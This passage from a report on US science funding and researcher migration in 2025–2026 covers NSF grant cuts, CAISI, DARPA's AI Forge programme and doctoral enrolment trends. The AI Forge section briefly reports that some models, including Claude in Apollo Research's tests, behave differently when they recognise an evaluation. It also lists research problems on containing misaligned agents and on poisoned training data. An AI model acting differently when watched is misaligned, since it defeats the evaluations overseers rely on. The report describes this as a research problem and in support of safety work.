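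Universities and researchers won many of the early lawsuits, but in August 2025 the Supreme Court made it harder to restore grants through such victories. By five votes to four, it let the NIH, which funds medical research, go ahead with cancelling about $780 million in grants. The majority thought that researchers seeking their money should go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears financial claims against the government. That court can award compensation but generally can't order an agency to reinstate a grant, so a professor might win there long after the laboratory's students had left. Dismissed Turkish academics had a similar problem when court rulings came too late or universities ignored them.

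The administration has had less success in cutting payments for the indirect costs of grants. *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026) reports that courts had rejected every attempt to cap these payments, and that Congress then used the 2026 budget to bar NSF and several other agencies from changing the rates.

The settlements quickly restored money that laboratories needed to pay salaries. The harm to academic independence will be harder to measure. University presidents now know roughly how much a dispute with the government costs, and some will restrain their own staff to avoid one.

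### Who decides which research to fund

In August 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to have senior political appointees review new grants, and told the appointees not to defer routinely to peer reviewers. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later proposed a rule that would build political control into the regulations for federal grants. Supporters argue that voters can remove elected officials who waste money but not the scientists on review panels, who often apply to the same agency for grants themselves. Opponents expect appointees with no training in a field to reject sound proposals, and researchers to stop writing proposals that might offend the appointees.

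In late November 2026, a continuing resolution was blocking the rule, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026). Continuing resolutions are temporary laws that keep agencies running until Congress agrees on full budgets. They expire within months, so the block could lapse unless Congress renews it.

NSF has lost most of the people who could resist political direction. The National Science Board, a panel of eminent scientists and engineers, set the agency's policies and approved its largest awards until April 2026, when the White House dismissed all its members. The seats were still empty in September. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, traces the board's weakness to 2012, when Congress stopped requiring the Senate to confirm its members. Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, also estimates that the agency has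 lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025.

NSF has had no permanent director since spring 2025, and its acting director will leave at the end of 2026. In November Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the Senate's health committee, cancelled the vote on the nominee, Jim O'Neill, over O'Neill's conduct as acting head of the Centers for Disease Control. AIP expects any vote to take place in the next Senate, which Democrats will control.

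### Why budget totals mislead

For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57 percent. Congress cut it by 3.4 percent, to $8.75 billion, and kept the agency's research account level. Someone looking only at the budget would conclude that little had changed.

The number of new grants fell much further. 文 (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese summary of a report in Nature, gives a forecast of about 6,100 new awards for the year. That is 46 percent below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the lowest number since the early 1980s. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, has slightly later figures from Grant Witness, a non-profit group that tracks federal research money:

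| By mid-September | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New awards | 8,600 | 6,200 | −28% |
| Money committed | $8.1 billion | $6.3 billion | −22% |

Scott Delaney, a founder of Grant Witness, told Quinn that NSF had effectively finished making grants by then, so the final total was probably close to 6,200, or about 45 percent below the earlier average. The fall looks smaller in the table because fiscal 2025 was also a bad year.

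Earlier counts were less reliable. In June, van Deelen (2026) reported in the earth science magazine Eos that NSF had made an eighth as many new grants as in 2025. That figure seems to compare part of one year with all of another, and agencies make many of their awards in the summer.

Much of the fall comes from a change in how NSF pays. It used to pay many grants in yearly instalments. In 2026 it told staff to pay most new grants in full at the start, and it also paid off what it owed on older ones. This means the number of new grants can fall sharply even when total spending stays the same.

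Suppose a programme has $12 million a year and makes 20 new grants annually, each worth $600,000 over three years. If it pays each grant in yearly instalments of $200,000, it can support 60 grants at a time. The table shows what happens if it starts paying new grants in full up front but keeps paying old ones in instalments.

| Year | Paid on old grants | Left for new grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
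| Before the change | $8 million | $4 million | 20 |
| First year | $8 million | $4 million | 6 or 7 |
| Second year | $4 million | $8 million | 13 |
| Third year | None | $12 million | 20 |

The programme makes about 20 fewer grants over the first two years, a full year's worth, although its budget is unchanged. If it paid off all the old grants immediately, it could make no new ones in the first year and would be back to 20 in the second. Either way, the loss happens only once. NSF already paid many grants in full, so the real effect should be smaller than in this example.

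This change helps professors who already have the whole grant, because they don't need to worry about next year's budget, although the government can still cancel the grant. If Congress keeps NSF's budget steady, the number of new grants should partly recover within a few years. Researchers who needed a first grant in 2026 will have lost the most, because the money went to people who already had one.

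The same has happened in medicine. NIH committed its whole budget in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, but according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), it made significantly fewer awards and made them later in the year. AAMC represents medical schools, which depend on this money, but its counts come from public records. A laboratory can lose its junior staff while it waits for a late grant, as the earlier studies of interrupted NIH grants found.

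### Where NSF's money went

NSF also put $1 billion of its 2026 budget in a central account that its ordinary programmes could not use. An NSF employee told Nature that most of the money was for the Major Research Challenges programme, which covers advanced materials, AI and other favoured subjects. Neal Lane, who directed NSF under President Clinton, said that holding back so much in a single year was unprecedented.

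In June, managers in one unit of the mathematics and physical sciences directorate learned that their budget would be 30 percent below the previous year's $260 million. According to van Deelen, a memo obtained by Science told staff to withdraw grants they had already recommended and added, "Please do not communicate anything to PIs", meaning the professors who lead projects. A professor close to receiving a grant could therefore have been recruiting students for it without knowing the money was gone.

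Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compares NSF's plan for 2026 with 2024. Congress gave NSF's research account $7,176.5 million in both years. The directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which supports research close to practical use, gained $283 million, or 46 percent. The six older directorates, including computing, lost a total of $860 million, or 16 percent. Most of the money that did not go to TIP went to cross-cutting programmes, administration and polar research.

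Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, but all six older directorates did. TIP's growth looks unusually fast in Widder's comparison because TIP had just taken the largest cut of any directorate. It had received about $880 million in 2023, so its $901 million in 2026 returned it to roughly its previous size. This recovery does not explain why the older directorates fell below the limit.

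The $860 million and the $1 billion probably overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. NSF staff told Science that they suspected the money was for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion TIP programme that was not in the 2026 budget. NSF has not confirmed this.

X-Labs gives independent teams $10 million to $50 million a year, paid as they reach agreed milestones. A single X-Lab could receive as much in one year as NSF gave all 11 *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* projects combined. The case for X-Labs is that some problems need a large, stable team of scientists and engineers, which a professor with a few students can't assemble. NSF says the programme will take on problems that conventional university and company laboratories find hard to pursue. In *A New Model for Science Funding*, Ruiz (2026) interviewed the two officials responsible and called X-Labs the first programme of its kind in the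 federal government.

NSF's spokesperson gave a similar defence of the fall in new grants, saying that the agency was concentrating on longer and larger awards. The policy is reasonable in principle. If NSF gives one team the money that five used to share, the number of grants falls by more than the amount of research. But the money that NSF had committed also fell, by 22 percent. NSF can carry unspent money into the next year, so some of that drop may be a delay.

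Larger awards could help AI safety research if NSF chose to fund it, since experiments on large models are expensive. Fewer awards would hurt the small university groups where many students first take up the field. Universities may also receive a smaller share of the money. Widder calculates that colleges and universities receive about 80 percent of NSF's research and education money, while the law sent 41 percent of TIP's 2025 budget to small businesses.

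### What happened to computing

Computer science has probably lost less money than most other fields. Of the six older directorates, social sciences lost 40 percent of their budget, biology 27 percent, geosciences 22 percent and engineering 17 percent. The average loss was 16 percent, so the other two (computing, and mathematics and physical sciences) must have lost less than 16 percent of their combined budget, though each lost more than 5 percent.

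The number of new computing awards seems to have fallen much more than the budget. According to a commercial vendor's blog, CISE, NSF's computing directorate, made 474 awards, compared with a usual 838. That would be a fall of 43 percent, close to the fall for the whole agency, but the blog is a weak source and its count may not cover the full year. The change in how NSF pays grants would explain much of why awards fell more than the budget.

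The administration's support for AI has protected some research. By August the social science directorate had made 84 new awards, about 11 percent of its average. These were reportedly mostly for AI, decision-making and the neuroscience of thinking, while sociology, economics and political science received none. AI safety also needs some of the neglected subjects, for instance to study how people use AI systems or how institutions respond when the systems fail.

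NSF says on its *Super Intelligence* page that it invests over $700 million a year in AI. The page has that title because on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Anyone counting AI grants by keyword will now have to search for both terms. In summer 2026, NSF also announced 12 funding calls worth more than $1.5 billion for basic research. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes the centre NSF opened in September to help researchers obtain computing power.

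Little of this money is specifically for safety. The largest federal AI research effort, the Genesis Mission, uses AI to speed up science and had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). A university department could therefore receive more federal money for AI and still have less for research on whether AI systems are safe.

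### The government's own AI testers

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that the centre would support American innovation. The centre kept its work on national security risks, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

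For fiscal 2026 the White House proposed to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, more than a quarter. Congress instead raised it by 2.3 percent, to $1.18 billion, but the increase went largely to repairing buildings. According to Zhang, NIST's research funding fell by 1.5 percent while its construction budget rose by 45 percent.

The testing centre receives $10 million a year from NIST's budget, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

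In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

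Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both may be right. The end of publication already does harm, because university researchers can't check or build on unpublished tests and foreign governments have less reason to rely on them.

OpenAI has asked for the centre to have more money. In June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but would not by itself make it independent. Congress would also still have to provide the money that the bill authorises.

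### AI Forge

The best evidence that the administration wants some AI safety research is AI Forge, a programme that pays universities to work on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs it with NSF and CAISI. The programme comes from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for research on these three subjects.

DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that sets out the initiative's agenda, argues that companies neglect some problems that matter to the military because solving them brings no quick profit, which is close to the usual argument for public research. Officials agreed on the agenda at a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The agenda has 15 research problems, five in each subject, and DARPA plans to revise them every six months.

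Many of these would fit easily into the programme of any AI safety conference:

| Subject | Examples of problems |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict a model's behaviour from its internal mechanisms; trace a failure that began many steps earlier |
| Control | Build models that stop and ask when they are unsure; contain AI agents that may have the wrong goals |
| Resistance to attack | Limit the damage from poisoned training data; protect groups of AI agents when an enemy has taken over some of them |

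One of the control problems is that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research found with Claude. Solving it would help civilian evaluators as much as military ones. Project teams are also expected to release their results under open-source licences, so researchers in other countries could use them.

The military purpose affects which questions researchers can ask. In this agenda, control mostly means that a system does what its operator intends, so a project on whether the operator should be using the system would not fit. The agenda also states that the benefits of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data after its release, outweigh the risks in military use, and it calls for research on making such systems secure. A researcher who suspected that the risks were greater would need other funding.

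The projects are small and short. In its request for information *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round limited each project to $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing. Six projects at that limit would cost $9 million, slightly less than NSF gave the 11 *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* projects, though NSF spread its money over several years.

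GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the site on which the programme runs, sets out other terms. Each university may submit one proposal per round, on one problem. The project leader must spend at least a fifth of their time on it for 12 months. The money can pay for professors, postdocs, and students' stipends and tuition. The government separately supplies cloud computing and access to models. That access may be worth more to a university than the grant, because companies control the most advanced models.

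A professor could put a doctoral student on an AI Forge project for a year but would need another grant for the rest of the degree, and NSF is making far fewer of those. The programme is therefore better suited to adding staff and computing to existing groups than to training new researchers.

Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers may take part if the government approves them before the team presents its proposal, and even permanent residents have to fill in extra forms. Such checks are normal for military research, but they narrow the choice of people in a field that depends heavily on foreign students.

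Universities want to take part. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request in June 2026, and in August the site listed 129 institutions, including MIT, Berkeley, Harvard and Columbia. At six awards a year, fewer than one in twenty would receive money. Harvard and Columbia were willing to join, which also shows that a dispute with the White House has not cut a university off from every agency.

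Some people in the AI safety community have welcomed the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. The post may be right that this route would otherwise be closed, since few academic papers reach the people who buy military software.

In August, AI Forge's site listed no active projects or published outcomes. Its projects last a year, so any that started later could not finish before the second half of 2027. AI Forge relies on CAISI, which has no permanent director, and on NSF, which is about to lose its acting director.

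## Doctoral students, faculty and emigration in the United States, 2025 to 2026

An agency can cut grants within a year, but the number of researchers changes more slowly. In 2025 computing departments awarded a record number of doctorates but took on far fewer new students for the degree. Emigration is harder to measure, because nobody counts the scientists who leave the country and most surveys record only what people intend to do.

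### Record doctorates and fewer new students

The best figures for computing are in the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of doctorate-granting departments in the United States and Canada. At 63 departments that had answered every year since 2020, 1,446 students began a computer science doctorate in autumn 2025, 15 percent fewer than the year before. The same departments awarded 1,351 doctorates in the 2024–25 academic year, 16 percent more than the year before.

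The Computing Research Association also compared a larger group of departments that answered in both 2024 and 2025. These figures include computer engineering and information science:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New doctoral students | 3,419 | 2,982 | −12.8% |
| All doctoral students | 18,093 | 17,686 | −2.2% |
| Doctorates awarded | 1,790 | 2,048 | +14.4% |
| New master's students | 22,681 | 19,282 | −15.0% |

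Admissions and degrees can move in opposite directions because a doctorate takes five or six years. The association attributes the record to the large intakes of the early 2020s. Most of the 1,714 students who started in 2021, the largest of these intakes, should graduate in 2026 and 2027, so the number of new PhDs may stay high for a while. Students who started in 2025 will finish around 2030 or 2031, which is why the association expects fewer PhDs in the early 2030s. Until then, the number of graduates will be almost useless for measuring the effects of the events of 2025.

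One small intake does not establish a trend. New enrolments also fell in 2022, and the 2025 intake was still 18 percent larger than the 2020 intake, though 2020 was a pandemic year.

According to the Computing Research Association, about 70 percent of new computer science doctoral students whose residency departments knew came from abroad, as did 64 percent of those who graduated. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) put the share lower, at nearly half, for all AI-relevant PhDs, probably because that group includes subjects with fewer foreign students. A change in visa policy can therefore affect a large part of the field's training.

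### Professors

Computing departments also reported fewer professors in 2025. At 89 departments, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6 percent, associate professors by 1.1 percent and full professors by 5.4 percent, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. It was the first time since 2020 that all three ranks had shrunk together.

Of the 267 professors who left, 39 percent retired, 38 percent moved to another academic post, and 20 people, or 7.5 percent, took a job outside universities. The categories do not show how many of the academic posts were abroad. Departments that failed to fill a vacancy most often said that candidates had turned them down.

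The fall in faculty numbers is less certain than the fall in student numbers. Departments reported 295 new tenure-track hires and 267 departures, so the total should have risen. This discrepancy may have arisen because some departments left part of the questionnaire blank in one of the years. A fall that large would also make computing an exception, because Higher Ed Dive reports that the number of tenure-track professors at American colleges rose by 7 percent in 2025, the largest increase since at least 2016. Johnson and Schneider (2026) found that voluntary turnover among college employees had largely returned to its pre-pandemic level and was lowest among tenure-track professors.

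### Fewer offers for autumn 2026

Universities had made most of their offers for autumn 2025 before they knew how severe the disruption would be, so the offers for autumn 2026 better show its effects. Miller and Smith's *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* reports that 55 leading research universities accepted 15 percent fewer doctoral applicants across all subjects than the year before, after a substantial reduction in new students in 2025. Applications from abroad fell by 21 percent, while domestic applications rose by 3 percent.

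Universities cut places for American applicants too, although more of them had applied. A university that admits a doctoral student commits to supporting the student for the whole degree, and some universities now let a department admit students only if it already has the money. When a cancelled grant leaves a student without funding halfway through a degree, the university often pays for the rest, which leaves fewer places for new students. Some of the students who lost funding have had to change their topic or supervisor and will finish more than a year late.

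Miller and Smith work for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for research funding, but the numbers come from the universities' own admissions records. The association does not give a separate figure for computing.

### Funding, visas and jobs

Lack of money probably explains most of the fall in offers. A shortage of applicants cannot be the main reason, because computing departments received more than 47,000 doctoral applications in 2025 and accepted about 6,000. Even if a fifth of the foreign applicants had stayed away, the departments could have filled every place, though perhaps with weaker candidates.

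Visas matter more for who applies and who arrives. Agarwal notes in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* that the United States issued a third fewer student visas in 2025. Mulvey and Owens (2026), in *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions*, surveyed the heads of 81 physics and astronomy departments. More than half of the departments had made fewer offers to foreign applicants for 2026, while about as many had increased offers to Americans as had cut them. A shortage of money alone should have reduced both. The effects of money and visas are still hard to separate, because a department that can afford fewer students may prefer Americans, who don't need visas and can apply for NSF fellowships.

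Physics Today reports that some foreign doctoral students already in the United States are hurrying to finish, skipping visits home, or collecting a master's degree in case they have to leave before completing the doctorate.

New master's enrolments in computing fell by about as much as doctoral ones in 2025, although master's students usually pay fees and do not depend on research grants. This suggests that visas were already having an effect that year.

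A weaker job market for programmers may also have discouraged master's students. The Decoder, summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that entry-level jobs are shrinking as AI makes people more productive in work such as software development. But a poor job market should make a doctorate more attractive, since doctoral students receive a stipend and can delay looking for a job. Domestic applications to computing doctorates rose by 44 percent between 2022 and 2025, which fits that explanation.

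Companies have long hired most new computing PhDs. Among graduates whose jobs their departments knew, companies hired 60 percent in 2020, 55 percent in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025. The universities' share fell back to 33 percent in 2025, from 40 percent in 2024. This might mean that there were fewer academic posts in 2025, but the shares had also moved by several points in earlier years. Competition from industry makes it hard for universities to keep people, but it can't explain a sudden fall in new students.

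### Scientists who planned to leave and scientists who left

In March 2025, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, asked doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical laboratories about their plans. The economists were already studying how these laboratories were run when the government began cutting science funding. They asked each question twice, once about the present and once about six months earlier:

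| | Six months earlier | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Likely to stay in the United States | 93% | 72% |
| Satisfied with or neutral about having pursued a PhD | 92% | 76% |

People may remember the past as happier than it was. To check for this, the economists used interviews from before the end of 2024, in which about a quarter of the respondents had already answered the question about satisfaction. The answers they gave at the time matched what they later remembered. The check did not cover the questions about leaving academia or the country.

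A more serious problem is the low response rate. The economists contacted more than 13,000 people and only 916 replied, about 7 percent. The most worried people may have been the most likely to answer. Sadun also said in the Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) that people don't always do what they say they intend to.

The American Institute of Physics measures actual departures by asking the previous year's physics PhDs each winter where they live, and asking their supervisors if they don't reply. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that 29 percent of foreign graduates from the 2024–25 academic year had left the country, up from 16 percent the year before. This was the largest one-year rise in three decades of data. Among American citizens, the share rose from about 5 percent to almost 12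 percent in two years. The institute did not ask why people had left. Many physicists take a first postdoctoral job abroad and later return, so some of these departures may be temporary.

Most computing graduates have stayed in the United States. Of the 2024–25 graduates of American universities whose location their departments knew, 93 percent took their first job in the country and 23 went to China. The true share who left may be higher, because the departments did not know where 621 of the 2,093 graduates had gone, and people abroad are probably harder to trace. Even so, the gap between the two fields is large, and American technology companies are an obvious reason for it.

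### Foreign recruitment schemes

Other governments saw an opportunity to attract foreign researchers. France's national research centre launched Choose CNRS in April 2025, and the European Union followed in May with Choose Europe for Science. *U.S. scientists are being lured abroad—and they aren't looking back* (Scoles, 2026) reports that individual European countries and regions run about 100 more schemes, and that Canada is spending more than $1 billion to recruit foreign scientists and bring Canadians home.

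Nobody has published a reliable total of the people these schemes have taken from the United States. In a report published in Fortune as *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026), the Associated Press concluded that there was no way to measure the overall change. The report quotes Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities, who thinks almost any university's research chief could name one or two leading professors who had left. A coalition that campaigns for federal research money counted losses to foreign schemes in more than half the states, but that count does not show how many scientists each state lost.

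The medical news site STAT surveyed 1,000 researchers with NIH funding, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. Thirteen percent said their laboratories had lost people to other countries because of changes in that funding, and 14 percent said immigration policy had forced people to turn down offers. These answers do not show how many people each laboratory lost.

Most of the scientists in these accounts work in medicine, physics or climate research. The schemes may have recruited some AI safety researchers, but no source names one.

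### Where AI researchers work

A few AI researchers have moved to China. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists Ling Haibin, who left Stony Brook University in New York for Westlake University in Hangzhou, and the computer vision specialist Liang Jie. The newspaper chose stories that had interested its readers, so the list is not a representative sample. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, left Berkeley to lead an AI institute at Tsinghua University that will search for new materials, according to The Straits Times' *Nobel-winning US chemist will move to China to lead AI institute* (2026).

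Broader data show that few established researchers have followed them. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers who had first degrees from China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had published at NeurIPS. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were in other countries. About half of those who stayed worked for companies, and most of the others were professors.

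Some of the ten who went to China are very influential. Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot AI in 2023, and its Kimi models are among the best available to download. A few researchers can therefore matter a great deal to the country they move to, as Qian Xuesen did to China in the 1950s.

The United States has lost more ground in attracting newcomers. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. For every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before last and 11 in the last year, so roughly half the decline happened in a single year. The drop may partly reflect people being slow to update their records. More AI researchers still enter the country than leave it, according to Fortune (2026).

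China now employs more of the researchers who publish at NeurIPS than the United States does. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a study of more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference, of whom 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022 the shares were 27 and 46 percent. The change came mainly from growth in China, which trained more of these authors as undergraduates and kept more of them to work there, while the United States kept 89 percent of its own.

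The exact shares depend on the method. For the 2022 conference, Sheehan and Zhuang cite 42 percent for the United States, not 46. Either way, the trend began before 2025, so the recent pressure on universities cannot have caused all of it. But the Carnegie China team names stricter American visa rules as one reason Chinese researchers stay in China.

China has had much less success in attracting foreigners. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

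### The China Initiative

American officials had already made many Chinese-born scientists feel unwelcome. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors charged a number of academics, often for failing to disclose links with China rather than spying. Many of the cases failed. They charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its defenders pointed out that Chinese theft of technology was real and that researchers must disclose foreign funding when they apply for federal grants.

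The investigations frightened far more people than the government charged. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a study of American scientists of Chinese origin, found that a majority feared investigation or prosecution. Some thought about leaving the country, especially junior professors and people with federal grants. Others, particularly in engineering and computer science, considered no longer applying for federal grants, which would leave them able to train fewer students.

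Scientists in the United States and China also collaborated less. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) cites a study of the China Initiative by Aghion and colleagues, who found that Chinese researchers with American co-authors shifted away from working with them after 2018 and that the quality of their publications fell. It also cites AlShebli and colleagues, who found that AI research has more impact when Americans and Chinese work together. This separation would hurt safety research because companies in both countries build advanced models, and researchers in each need to understand how the other tests them.

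Fear did not lead to a mass departure, at least among leading AI researchers. Of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study, 87 stayed in the United States through the initiative and the pandemic travel bans. That is a reason to expect fewer departures than the 2025 survey of biomedical scientists implies. But those researchers already had careers in the United States, while today's students are still deciding whether to start one there.

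### Those who see no cause for alarm

Some commentators think the fall in doctoral admissions is harmless or even overdue. Chance Layton of the National Association of Scholars, a conservative group, told The College Fix (*Ph.D. admissions fell 15% over past year as international applications drop*) that the decline is "not yet a concern" because the job market has not absorbed earlier graduates. Layton accepts that research cuts contributed, but thinks the main cause is the lack of foreign students.

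There is little sign that computing has too many PhDs, though some other subjects may well. Departments at American universities knew the employment status of 1,515 new computing PhDs, of whom 11 were unemployed.

Marguerite Bowling of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that whether the decline is alarming depends on its cause. She says students may be choosing good jobs over further study, and that enrolments had been falling since 2022. The timing partly fits computing, where new enrolments peaked in 2021. But if better jobs were the cause, domestic applications would have fallen, and they have risen.

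The White House also rejects the idea that American science is in decline. Its spokesperson Liz Huston told the Associated Press that Trump was "ending waste" and would keep the country the world leader in scientific innovation.

Bowling also suggests that if private funders won't fill the gap, people should ask whether the programmes are worth funding. This is a weak test for computing. Companies hire most of the graduates and clearly value their training, but a company that paid for a student's doctorate could not stop the graduate from joining a competitor, so it has little reason to pay.

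## A worked estimate of the loss to American AI safety research

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much AI safety research the United States will lose because of the pressure on its universities. The closest figures are broader. Agarwal reports in *Reports Say Cuts to Federal Research Funding Would Seriously Harm … Economies* that economists at American University expect a 25 percent cut in federal research spending to reduce national income about as much as the 2008 financial crisis did, but a figure for the whole economy doesn't help much in estimating the loss to one small field.

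*The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (Brown, 2026) comes closer. It models engineering professors at 146 research universities, starting from spending records at Boston University, where 13 percent of the professors in science, engineering and medicine accounted for 54 percent of the research money. Brown assumed that engineering schools elsewhere had the same pattern, then modeled a 40 percent cut to their funding, as the White House had proposed. In the model, 26 universities had more than half of their engineering professors spending under $100,000 a year on research before the cut, too little to run a group. After the cut, that number rose to between 36 and 69 if every university lost the same share of its money, and to roughly 85 if the most research-intensive ones lost a smaller share than the rest.

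Those numbers are probably too high even for the cut that the White House wanted and Congress rejected. Brown took 40 percent off all research spending, but by Brown's figures the federal government paid for only $55 billion of the $97 billion that universities spent on research in 2022. Brown's model also describes who has money, not how much research they do with it.

### The formula

A rough estimate for AI safety needs four numbers:

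*Loss = universities' share of output × fall in their research input × response of output to input × share of the loss that nobody replaces*

Suppose universities do half of the country's AI safety research and their money falls by a fifth. If output falls in proportion to money, universities produce a fifth less, which is 10 percent of the national total. If companies and charities then make up a quarter of that, the country loses 7.5 percent:

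0.5 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.075

The result is a yearly loss compared with what the country would otherwise have produced, not with the previous year's output. The field is growing so fast that the two comparisons give very different results.

### Choosing the inputs

This estimate needs the universities' share of American safety research, rather than the earlier figure of 11 to 22 percent, which is American universities' share of the world's safety papers. Strauss and colleagues divided each joint paper among its authors' institutions and counted 438 safety papers from six leading universities and 255 from five AI companies, so the universities' share was 63 percent. ETO's broader counts give almost the same share: the five American universities that published the most safety articles had 2,313, and the six most productive American companies had 1,331.

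Counting people gives universities a much lower share. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, lists 620 technical staff at safety organisations, about 105 of them in groups at American universities. Excluding groups that clearly work abroad, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, leaves about 450 staff, 23 percent of them at the universities. The list misses many academics, so 23 percent is a lower bound. The estimate uses shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.65 for its low, middle and high cases, and the middle one matches universities' share of all American AI publications.

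Money is the easiest research input to measure. Federal money is about 57 percent of research funding in Brown's figures, so a 10 percent federal cut removes a little under 6 percent of a university's research funding.

The size of the federal cut is harder to judge. Congress kept NSF's budget nearly level, and computing lost between 5 and 16 percent of its budget. But Grant Witness' *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026) found that the budgets of newly awarded projects fell by more than 25 percent in fiscal 2025, to about $6 billion, although NSF reported spending its full appropriation. The number of computing awards fell by 43 percent. AAU gives the same figures as the vendor's blog and compares the same point in each year, so the figures are better evidence than they first seemed.

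Federal cuts of 10, 25 and 43 percent reduce total funding by about 5, 15 and 25 percent. The high case is unlikely, because much of the fall in awards is a one-time effect of NSF paying for whole grants at the start.

Universities with better researchers attract more money, so comparing rich and poor universities would exaggerate the effect of funding on research output. Economists have therefore looked for changes in funding that are unrelated to the quality of the researchers. *The Impact of Money on Science* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2015) uses unexpected college football results, which shift universities' research budgets without changing the quality of their scientists.

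The study by Babina and colleagues is a better guide to the effect of a cut. The researchers in it lost 14 percent of their total funding and published about 15 percent fewer papers. Output fell roughly in proportion to funding, so the middle case uses an elasticity of 1, though the study counted only biomedical papers.

Output could fall by less if researchers drop their least useful spending first. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) models a scientist's output as αB^γR^(1−γ), where α is the scientist's productivity, B is money, R is research time and γ is less than 1. If γ were 0.5 and the scientist worked the same hours, 15 percent less money would reduce output by about 8 percent (√0.85 ≈ 0.92). The low case uses γ = 0.5.

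It also matters which researchers lose the money. In one of the paper's calculations, 85 percent more funding produced 160 percent more output because of who received it. A cut that fell on the most productive people would do disproportionate harm, as the loss of eminent scientists did in Germany. So would a cut that left many groups too small to function. The high case of 1.2 is a guess.

**The share of lost federal money that nobody replaces** is 0.7 in the middle case, because other funders covered about a third of the loss in the study by Babina and colleagues. The low and high cases are guesses. The low case is 0.4, because AI safety has richer private backers than biology. The high case is 0.9, which assumes that companies and donors mostly spend what they would have spent anyway.

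### Three cases

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities' share of output | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Fall in research input | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Response of output to input | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Share that nobody replaces | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Loss of American output** | **0.25%** | **5%** | **18%** |

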